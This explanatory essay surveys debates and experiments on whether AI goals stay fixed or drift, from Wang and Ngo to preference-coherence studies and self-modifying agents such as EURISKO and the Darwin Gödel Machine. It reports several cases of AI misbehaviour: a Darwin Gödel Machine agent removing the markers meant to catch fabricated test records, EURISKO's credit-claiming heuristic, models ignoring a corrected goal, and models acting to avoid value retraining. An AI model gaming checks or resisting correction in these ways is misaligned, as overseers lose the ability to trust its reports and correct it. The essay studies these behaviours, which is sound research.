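Whether this answers Wang depends on how well a mind can keep track of why it wants things. Suppose a household robot starts with the goal of pleasing its owner, learns that tidy rooms please her, and adopts tidiness as a goal. Later she comes to prefer a little mess. A perfect maximiser would drop tidiness at once. But if the robot has 10,000 derived goals and time to recheck 20 a day, it rechecks each one only every 500 days. In the meantime, it pursues tidiness whether or not this pleases anyone, and derives further goals from it. The original goal stays in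 memory unchanged, but it explains less and less of what the robot does.

Wang didn't think this made AGI safe. He compared the hope of designing a safe AI to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He thought safety would come mainly from education, meaning control over what the system experiences, especially early on. But no one could control all of its experience, and even an AI with good goals could do harm out of ignorance in a new situation. He also thought researchers would have to learn how to educate such systems by working with "baby AGIs", so they could not solve the safety problem before building them.

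One reader of the dialogue replied that people are bad at educating children, many of whom grow up to be awful, and that an AGI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that keep most adults in check. Another thought developers would have far more control over an AGI's upbringing than parents have over a child's. Even so, if Wang is right that safety depends on education and that nobody yet knows how to educate an AGI, that seems a reason to build such systems slowly. Wang disagreed because he thought nobody had enough evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

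### Loosemore on many weak constraints

Another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, contrasted two ways of motivating a mind. In a "goal stack", the top goal is a statement such as "make people happy". The AI works out subgoals from it and carries them out, so all its actions depend on how it interprets the statement. In Loosemore's alternative, a very large number of weak constraints influence each choice at once, and the AI chooses the option that best fits them overall. He thought this would be a more realistic model of intelligence and a safer one, because no single instruction could lead the AI to do something absurd.

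Suppose an AI has 100 constraints, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half are wrong is below one in 10²³. But if the AI learned all its constraints from the same people's feedback, one mistake in the feedback could distort most of them in the same direction. The safety of the design depends much more on whether the errors are independent than on the number of constraints.

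A self-modifying AI would reject a sudden edit that removed its concern for people, because the edit would violate many constraints. But it might accept a long series of small edits with the same result, since each would have to satisfy only the constraints in force at the time. In the alliance between the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers, two such steps were enough to reverse a goal.

Loosemore also argued that an AI able to understand nuance would realise that its stated goal might not match what people want, and that an AI unable to realise this would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. The usual reply is that an AI could realise this and not care. This reply works if the AI has a goal stack, but it is weaker against Loosemore's own design, in which the AI's knowledge of people's wishes could be one influence on its choices. Loosemore denied that anyone would manage to build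 an intelligent maximiser, while his opponents were describing how one would behave.

### Petersen and Totschnig on reasoning about final goals

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) argues that even the paperclip goal is too complicated for anyone to write down. It is unclear whether staples or C-clamps would count, or whether a paperclip would count if it were 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it snapped when used. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that turned all the paper and people into paperclips would defeat its own goal. Programmers could settle some of these questions beforehand but not all, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal.

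Learning a final goal at first seems impossible because of what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma", after the philosopher David Hume. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard that supplied the reason was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

Petersen's solution starts from the observation that people spend much of their lives working out what they really want, beginning with vague aims and making them more specific. He thinks an agent can do this by looking for coherence among its aims, beliefs and possible plans. For instance, a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips has to change, and so does a goal of making them from a material that doesn't exist. Coherence can rule out goals, but he considers it too formal to be a goal itself.

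Petersen then tries to argue from coherence to ethics. An agent that plans coherently must cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant, so the machine will care about whatever carries on its purpose. It will also see that its makers stand in the same relation to it as it does to its descendants, and that their purposes connect with those of other people. In the end it has to find a goal that coheres with everyone's, and he thinks finding one is very close to ethical reasoning.

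Petersen's argument is weakest where it extends backward, from a machine's successors to its makers. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to care what its successors do, because they will affect how many paperclips there are, but this gives it no reason to adopt its makers' aims. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that favoured reproduction, yet very few conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible. Petersen also acknowledges Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent.

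Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way at about 30 per cent. His argument has about six steps, so each would have to be roughly 82 per cent likely, given the ones before it, to reach that figure. He also allows that a machine might have a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size, and that his argument would offer no protection against it.

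In 2020 the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued that a general AI could come to revise its final goal. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can pursue a given goal without supervision, while philosophers usually mean that it can decide for itself what to pursue. According to the standard argument, no AI could rationally choose a new final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve its current one. Totschnig replies that this argument treats the goal as separate from the AI's understanding of the world. He argues that a general AI has to develop that understanding as it learns, and that its goal may change as a result.

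De Blanc's agent, which adopts quantum physics and finds that its old definition of temperature no longer applies, is a small example. But that agent looks for the translation closest to its old goal, so a change in understanding need not lead to a very different goal. Totschnig's conclusion is most convincing when the old goal doesn't determine how it should be translated into the new terms. The conclusion is also not particularly reassuring about safety, because an AI that can reason its way to abandoning a bad goal may be able to abandon a good one the same way.

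### Why a goal would stand outside the reasoning it directs

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asked why writers on AI risk often imagine a final goal wrapped around everything else in the mind. In this picture, the goal determines which abilities the mind uses, but nothing the mind learns can change the goal. The mind relies on its abilities for all the difficult work, since wanting paperclips doesn't help anyone work out how to win at chess. Human beings have no such "wrapper", and they became far more capable than other apes without one. The argument for goal preservation explains why a mind with a wrapper would keep it, but not how the mind would get one.

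Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that unstable goals tend to become stable because stable minds are better at steering the future. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. Human-Alice might keep turning on a switch that werewolf-Alice keeps turning off, wasting much of what they both have.

| What happens | Value for human-Alice | Value for werewolf-Alice |
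|---|---|---|
| They keep undoing each other's work | 50 | 10 |
| Human-Alice chains up the werewolf | 90 | 0 |
| They merge into one agent with a compromise goal | 80 | 20 |

Human-Alice would most like to chain up the werewolf, but if she can't, both do better by merging than by fighting. Either way, Alice's goals become more settled, and she didn't need a stable goal to begin with. Both versions of her want stability, but they disagree about whose goals should become permanent.

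Petersen discusses a character similar to Bensinger's Alice, taken from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so she books painful operations for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic. When Tuesday comes, she does care and wants to cancel, so she has to hire thugs in advance to drag her there. Petersen uses Hortense to show that the boundary between oneself and others is blurred, which he hopes will lead to concern for everyone. Bensinger uses Alice to explain how a single fixed goal could arise. The stories support both ideas about equally well, since cooperating with one's other selves could mean respecting their aims or merging all their aims into one fixed goal.

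A person's goals can change without setting their earlier and later selves against each other. In a later post, nostalgebraist describes someone who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. The adult isn't undoing the child's work, and the child would probably not have tried to prevent the change. Bensinger's argument applies better to a mind whose goals alternate or conflict than to one whose goals develop in a single direction.

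Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejected the idea that a mind has a definite list of true values. He argued that a learner's values depend on the situation, so a new situation may require a new value. For example, someone whose everyday values include honesty and kindness may find these little help in choosing between charities. So they try utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. It works for charities, but it might also require them to steal from a neighbour and donate the money. They can then amend it, confine it to questions about charity, or reject it. Pope thinks this is roughly what moral philosophy is, and that any system able to acquire values would probably do something similar.

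An agent can therefore have a good reason to add a value even when it wants to protect the ones it has. Pope also concludes that alignment can be partial. If an AI's values only partly match people's, the future could still contain much of what people care about. This is reassuring only if the AI doesn't optimise too hard, because a powerful optimiser tends to push things to extremes, which can be disastrous for any value it lacks. An AI that cared about health and safety but not freedom might keep everyone in perfect health under permanent guard.

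Vladimir Nesov's answer was more hopeful about AIs with no clear goals. He expected these "proto-agents" to have no fanatical dedication to anything, and to start by trying to find out what was worth doing. If they had learned mostly from human writing, they might give considerable weight to what humans want in that search, even if people had lost control by then. He described this as hoping for a "technical miracle". An AI without a fixed goal could also decide to build one with a fixed goal, because an agent with settled aims would use the universe more efficiently.

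Another participant pointed out that a mind whose aims kept shifting would still pursue most of the usual instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. An AI without a wrapper would be less dangerous in one respect, because it could change its mind about a bad goal, but it could still gain power over people in the meantime.

### How scattered values could become simple ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how a mind with many values might move towards a single one through *value systematization*, which he defines as learning to treat one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. In ethics, utilitarianism replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare.

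Simplicity pushes the process towards a few broad values, while conservatism favours keeping the values and goals one already has. A person who cares a lot about simplicity may start out valuing honesty for its own sake, then become a utilitarian and begin lying whenever it seems useful. Honesty has then changed from a final goal to an instrumental one, though the person's behaviour might not change until a lie would do some good.

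Ngo worries that the same could happen to an AI whose training had given it mostly acceptable values.

| Values learned in training | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, getting more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |

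The outcome in the last row would be good, but nobody knows how to predict which outcome a system will reach. Values can also become narrower. If an AI wants resources and developers train it further in settings where money is the only resource, it might end up wanting only money. Ngo thinks this narrowing could make an AI safer, because a hidden goal that rarely affects what the AI does might disappear during training.

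A commenter objected that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to replace them when it discovers a simpler value W that would generate all three. It can use W as a shortcut for quick decisions and still care about X, Y and Z. The commenter argued that an ideal agent would never confuse the shortcut with the values it stands in for, and attributed people's tendency to do so to human value drift.

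Ngo replied that X, Y and Z are usually not well defined. Many people say it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to save the five. They also say killing with a lever is morally no different from killing with one's hands. Their values don't determine how to resolve this contradiction, so they can't really keep those values exactly as they are. The commenter proposed modelling each rule as a utility function and adding the functions up, but this assumes that the rules already have precise weights, which Ngo denies.

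Both positions can be right about different agents. An agent that already had an exact utility function would have no use for systematisation and would treat W only as a shortcut. An agent with vague and conflicting values has to decide what those values mean, as Omohundro's system does when it makes its goals explicit. Ngo calls his account speculative and doubts that systematisation would go as far as producing a goal like maximising paperclips, because a mind at least as conservative as people would hesitate to adopt a goal so alien to its earlier values. A superintelligence would presumably still think in terms of people and societies as well as molecules, so "human flourishing" might be nearly as simple a concept for it as some arrangement of atoms.

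### What human beings can show

Nearly all these critics cite humans, the only general intelligences whose values anyone has watched change over whole lifetimes. People convert to religions and leave them, come to care about strangers or animals, and lose interest in ambitions that once shaped their lives. They often welcome these changes afterwards, and sometimes seek them out by travelling or studying.

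Defenders of fixed goals can reply that when an agent's goals seem to change, only its subgoals have changed. When Ebenezer Scrooge gives up hoarding for generosity, perhaps he always wanted to be happy and found a better way. But an observer can predict almost nothing about what Scrooge will do next from a goal that fits both the miser and the reformed man. Petersen similarly calls such a vague goal unhelpful. If a fixed goal is compatible with any change in behaviour, its being fixed has no consequences for safety.

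Humans have no separate, unchangeable goal, yet they are generally intelligent and carry out plans that last for decades. This refutes the claim that intelligence requires such a goal.

The human case is much less informative about self-modification, because people can't edit themselves freely. Someone who wants to stop craving cigarettes can't delete the craving and has to avoid certain places, ask friends for help or take medication that only partly works. When people do get some control over their desires, they often use it to make themselves more consistent, as Bensinger would predict. They make vows and sign contracts to bind their later selves. Most would also refuse Gandhi's pill. People seem to accept changes that come from argument or experience more readily than changes forced on them by a drug, but no one knows whether they would still let arguments change their values if they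 could easily prevent it.

Humans may also be unusual in how they revise their values. Ngo notes that people systematise their morals much more than their tastes in food, and he suspects that AIs will systematise their values less than people do, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than brains. People also revise their values among others with similar bodies and upbringings, who argue with them and can punish them. An AI could revise its values just as thoughtfully from a different starting point and arrive at values people would hate.

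### A resting state or a stage

By 2022, several defenders of the maximiser model agreed that the first general AIs might not have a single fixed goal. Yudkowsky had already said so in *What I Think, If Not Why*, which describes an AI whose values drift before becoming fixed. The remaining disagreement is about whether a mind's changeable goals would remain changeable.

Those who expect a mind to freeze its goals say that conflict between goals wastes resources, so a mind able to edit itself will eventually remove the conflict. Even Pope thinks that if a mind has many sufficiently intelligent parts, they should agree on a joint policy, which would make the mind act as though it had a utility function. Sceptics answer that if minds tended strongly towards a fixed goal, people would be much more single-minded than they are. New situations also keep exposing gaps in old values, so a mind that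 froze its values early might later get no guidance from them. One contributor to the 2022 discussion thought that the first transformative AI would probably have several separate drives and that a sufficiently advanced one would have a single goal. If so, the question is how long the first stage lasts.

Goertzel has since used results such as the contraction mapping theorem to look for conditions under which a mind could keep changing its goals without losing them. Suppose each round of revision at least halves the distance between any two goal systems. If the first revision moves an AI's goals by a distance of 1, the next moves them by at most 0.5, the next by at most 0.25, and so on, so they never end up more than 2 from where they started. The goals then settle without anyone locking them. But the theorem also implies that every starting point leads to the same final goals, so the revision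 rule would matter more in the end than the goals the makers chose. Nobody has shown that a real mind's revisions would behave like this.

In a 2026 online exchange about the orthogonality thesis, one participant argued that external selection also affects which goals AIs have, because over long periods the AIs that survive will mostly be those that are trying to survive, whatever goals their makers gave them. Another replied that AIs will probably be clever enough to lock in their values within a few years, so what matters is which goals they have at that point. The counterargument was that many companies are building many different AIs, and most of these AIs are unlikely to keep their goals fixed.

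Locking in values would not remove this pressure. Suppose no AI ever changes its goal, and a population starts with 99 AIs that never copy themselves and one that doubles its numbers every year. After ten years there are 1,024 of the second kind, 91 per cent of the total, and their goal has become the typical one in the population.

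## Experiments on whether trained models keep their values

The dispute about whether a mind's goals settle down or keep shifting has mostly concerned imagined systems, but researchers can now test real ones. A large language model gets whatever values it has from training, which adjusts billions of weights until the model's answers score well. Nobody writes a utility function for it, and no part of the network is designed to store a goal.

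A trained AI system doesn't fit neatly into either the fixed-utility model or the self-modifying one. Its weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so it can't rewrite its values through its own reasoning, whereas a self-modifiable goal system could. But its developers can change those values by training it further, and unlike a utility maximiser, it has no explicit goal against which to judge the change. Experimenters have to infer its values from its behaviour, so in these studies a system "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome more often than the alternative.

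### The whisky and gold test

An older experiment on self-modification used much simpler learners. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid on which an agent walks to a gold coin. Reaching the coin earns the agent 50 points and ends the round, and the agent loses 1 point for every step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points. If the agent drinks it, 90 per cent of its moves are random for the rest of the round, so it usually takes much longer to reach the gold.

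The researchers trained two versions of one program. The first used Q-learning, which values each action as if every later action will be the best one. The second used Sarsa, which values each action by what the program actually does next, including its random moves. Suppose the gold is 10 steps away for a sober agent and 60 steps away, on average, for a drunk one. Avoiding the whisky is then worth 50 − 10 = 40. Q-learning values drinking it at 5 + 50 − 10 = 45, so the first version drinks. Sarsa values drinking it at 5 + 50 − 60 = −5, so the second version walks around the flask. Both versions learned these behaviors in the experiment.

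The Q-learning program made the same mistake as the ignorant agent in the 2016 proofs. Sarsa reached the same decision as the realistic agent, but by trial and error. It had to get drunk many times to learn what whisky does, and it could do that only because it started each round sober. Leike and colleagues report that the Q-learning program also quickly learns to avoid the whisky if it updates its estimates from three steps of experience at a time instead of one.

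The test is now mainly of historical interest, since the programs were tiny by present standards. It also reveals little about goals, because a drunk agent still gets 50 points for the gold. The whisky damages the agent's ability to pursue its goal but doesn't change the goal. Researchers have since adapted the test for language models. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the instructions describe the flask only as an "item" worth 5 points, and the model has to discover the rest from experience.

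### How thoroughly further training changes values

Some kinds of training overwrite a language model's earlier values much more thoroughly than others. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on American survey questions. They used only questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently.

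To test whether a learned preference could be removed, researchers made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Among each version's answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across the versions. The researchers then trained every version again on various mixtures of the two parties' answers.

When this second round trained the model to imitate sample answers, a roughly balanced mixture made every version even-handed. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started, and the most partisan versions became even-handed only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could make certain versions even-handed.

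Two models that gave similar answers could also differ in how easily those answers changed. Liu and colleagues partly undid the last round of training by scaling down the changes it had made to the weights. This flipped 59 per cent of the Democratic answers in versions that had leaned Republican before leaning Democratic, and 1 per cent in versions that had leaned Democratic throughout. Some of this difference is expected, since undoing the training that reversed a preference should tend to restore the old one. But new training towards Republican answers also flipped more answers in the first group (37 per cent) than in the second (26 per cent).

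Preferences also passed from one model to another. Smaller models trained on a partisan model's answers to mathematics, reasoning and general-knowledge questions came to lean the same way, although the training data contained no opinion questions. An AI that trained its own successors might therefore pass on some of its values without anyone intending it. However, answers to multiple-choice surveys are very different from final goals, and results from small models may not hold for the most capable ones.

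### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A trained model could still behave like a maximiser if its preferences were consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claimed that coherent values emerge in language models as the models get larger. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this claim and found that the preferences of current models have a clear overall order but many small contradictions.

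Mazeika and colleagues had asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers under the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, then under the formula the model should pick the one with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), and more than 60 per cent of answers to open-ended questions named the option with the highest utility.

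Ajayi and colleagues thought that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices was too easy a test. They used an AI to write three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes, then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. Suppose a model prefers protecting a forest for ten years to opening a museum, and prefers protecting it permanently to protecting it for ten years. If it picks the museum over permanent protection, its preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller.

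Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences were free of such reversals.

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller Mini, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. Most of these models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering, but GLM-4.5 became less consistent. The models picked the better version 97 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly, so confusion about which version was better can't explain the reversals.

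The test is strict because a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 92 per cent chance of being in the right order, about 61 per cent of sequences would pass. The results are compatible with a rough utility function plus errors, but not with the exact utility function that the theorems about goal preservation assume.

Both studies also required the models to choose between options, which can create a preference where there was none. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test with the same countries in which a ranking appeared on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but a five-point scale that let the model value lives equally gave very different results. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, between 48.2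 and 100 per cent of stated preferences were neutral when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

Even a consistent preference ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

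| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task, against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when asked to, but offering them an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. This weakens the case for treating the measured utilities as goals in Omohundro's sense, because his argument concerns goals that guide action. The preferences may still matter, since harmful outcomes did affect the models' work. A model might also have disbelieved the sponsor's promise, or have learned to do its best whatever the reward.

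Researchers have also looked for preferences inside the network. In *The Value Axis* (2026), 50 models learned to pick a favoured word over random alternatives. An internal signal then responded most strongly to that word in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. But the signal may track the model's confidence that it is on the right course rather than how desirable it finds the word.

### Drift from an assigned goal

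A language model working as an agent usually gets its task from a system prompt, its operator's standing instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to such a goal under pressure. They used a simulation from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) in which the model manages a fund's investments. Its instructions might be to maximise profit, while it faces pressure from emails and news articles to cut emissions instead. No investment serves both aims, so its investments show which one it is pursuing.

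Menon and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with each model. GPT-4o mini drifted from its assigned goal, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio and a record of past decisions from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the model had to rank patients, most models recovered after a similar handover.

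The four models in the original 2025 study had been less reliable. To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared the share of its budget that a model put into the right investments with and without pressure. A fall from 80 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent with it, for example, gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions reduced them significantly.

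Another version of the experiment tested whether instrumental goals turn into final ones. The model had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

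Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When they replaced those actions with nonsense, the models that had drifted most tended to be disrupted most, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found fits this explanation. Neither study shows a change in the model's trained values, since the weights stay the same and a new conversation starts without the old pattern.

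Persisting with a goal can also be a fault. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the operator rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, replacing profit with emissions as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They would have scored well on a drift test that measured adherence to the first goal, even though they had failed to accept a correction.

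A model that drifts from its instructions may even be keeping a trained value. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, and put comments in the code that appealed to those values. One instruction was to save time by skipping a security check. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was disobeying this instruction in all ten runs, but it rarely disobeyed the opposite instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the pattern, as it drifted away from privacy. The programs were small, and Saebo and colleagues accept that the either-or choices were somewhat contrived.

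*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticises drift scores for combining different failures. An agent's goal may be missing from the text it is working from, or the goal may be present but the agent loses track of which object the goal refers to. The first failure needs reminders and the second needs better record-keeping, and either could occur without any change in the agent's values.

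### How models respond to changes in their own values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate the prospect of having their preferences changed. If a model gave one outcome a utility of 2 and another 0.5, they described a future in which it preferred the second to the first, and asked it to compare this future with other outcomes. They called the difference between the two utilities, here 1.5, the severity of the reversal. Greater severity correlated more strongly with low ratings in larger models. A realistic agent would show the same pattern.

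The ratings came from the same forced choices as the rest of the study, so they share its weaknesses. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason not to assume that a model would act on the ratings. Mazeika and colleagues say the ratings don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Arike and colleagues note that some models have acted to avoid having their values retrained, though models differ widely in this. Such behaviour shows how a model tends to act under particular prompts when its developers control the training. A model that improved itself would have to protect its values from its own edits, including edits that also changed how it reasoned about later ones, and tests on fixed weights can't show whether it would succeed.

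## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers built programs that edit themselves long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO, which searched for useful ideas in areas such as mathematics, chip design and a war game about spaceship fleets. Its knowledge consisted of heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try in a given situation. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as everything else it reasoned about, so heuristics could rewrite other heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth", which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery and helped determine how often the program used it.

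Lenat reported that one heuristic EURISKO had created soon reached almost the highest possible worth without doing any useful work. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to write because the heuristics could edit those too, so Lenat finally created a small core of the program that they could not modify. Another new heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were bad and the program should delete them, but by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

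The credit-claiming rule arose by trial and error, and the scoring system then promoted it. Lenat's definition of worth stayed the same, but in practice the program had begun to favour rules that were good at getting credit. Whether this was a change of goal depends on whether EURISKO's goal was what Lenat meant by worth or what earned a high score in practice.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

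In Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it that supplies instructions, tools and a working routine. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a version of the agent from an archive, which starts with one simple version.
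2. A language model reads the record of a task that this version failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The chosen version carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems with automatic scoring.
5. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

Versions with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be parents. If s is a version's score and c is the number of working versions it has produced, its chance of selection is proportional to

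σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A version that solves half the tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. After four offspring, it is only about twice as likely. Weak versions always keep some chance, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a better one possible later.

After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. It had gained a tool for editing part of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and it made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. When the same code was run with a different language model, the original version scored 19 per cent and the best version 59.5 per cent, so the improvement did not depend on one model.

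*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change. In one test, the agent had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and the median score rose from 0 to 0.71. The first version scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. When the researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed, the median stayed at 0. The system also gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. Its revised procedure helped it improve at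 an unrelated task, grading solutions to mathematics problems.

Most of these systems do not change the language model's weights. MASS, one of the exceptions that Pu and colleagues discuss, also retrains the model, then uses the new model to direct and evaluate further improvement. Its test lasted two cycles.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, concepts and their worth | The small core that Lenat protected |
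| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and working routine | Model weights, benchmark, parent selection and the procedure for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | All of these, and the procedure for proposing changes | Model weights, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
| MASS | The working routine and the model weights | The outer loop that alternates between changing the two |

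### A fixed score outside a changeable agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines parts of both models of an AI's goals. The experimenters' program judges every version of the agent by a fixed standard, as in the maximiser model, and the agent can rewrite most of the code that shapes its behaviour, as in the self-modifiable model. But the agent need not have that standard as its own goal.

In these experiments the benchmark ranks possible successors, whereas a central premise of the argument for goal preservation is that an agent ranks them by its present goals. If an edit told the agent to care about something else, the new version could still join the archive, and it would probably have many descendants if it scored well. A version that refused to edit itself in order to protect its instructions would have no descendants. The process resembles the haphazard stage of Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast,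 but it can't reach the freeze that follows, because no version controls the rules of selection.

Every version of the agent uses the same language model weights, which contain any values the model acquired in training. The experiment can therefore show what happens to the instructions, habits and safeguards in the surrounding code, but not whether the model's values would survive self-modification.

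The agent may also be poor at predicting what its edits will do. Rong He (2026) examined this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. In the cases analysed, the system picked a failed task at random to prompt each edit. If the edit addresses the cause of that failure, the new version should solve that task more often than it solves the other tasks its parent failed. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task that had prompted them, while chance would have given about 16. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

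Selection could still have produced the rising scores. Rong He simulated the SWE-bench run with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, but had no effect on average. In the median simulation, the best version solved 51 per cent of the tasks, compared with 50 per cent in the real run. Undirected changes would therefore have been enough, but the simulation doesn't rule out other explanations. An edit that helped equally with every task would also show no special effect on the one that prompted it. In a separate experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, fixed a failure 20 percentage points more often when it had feedback on that failure than on a similar one.

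An agent that can't tell whether an edit will fix a bug is unlikely to know whether the edit will alter its goals, unlike the realistic agent of the 2016 theorems. Which changes are kept then depends mostly on what the benchmark measures.

### When an agent defeats the measurement

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often the language model made up records of passing software tests it had not run. They inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the model reproduced the markers in its own text, it was making up a record. A version of the agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding made-up records and one for using tools every time it called the model.

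Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, and another scored a perfect 2. Sakana AI, a company involved in the research, said in its 2025 announcement of the system that an agent had removed the markers the check was meant to detect. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. EURISKO's rule had corrupted the score in a similar way four decades earlier. In both cases, the part that calculated the score was intact, but the program could alter the information used in the calculation.

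This was a change in behaviour, but the experimenters' objective stayed the same. The result does not show that the language model had acquired a desire for high scores, because a version that removed the markers by accident would have received the same perfect score and advantage in selection.

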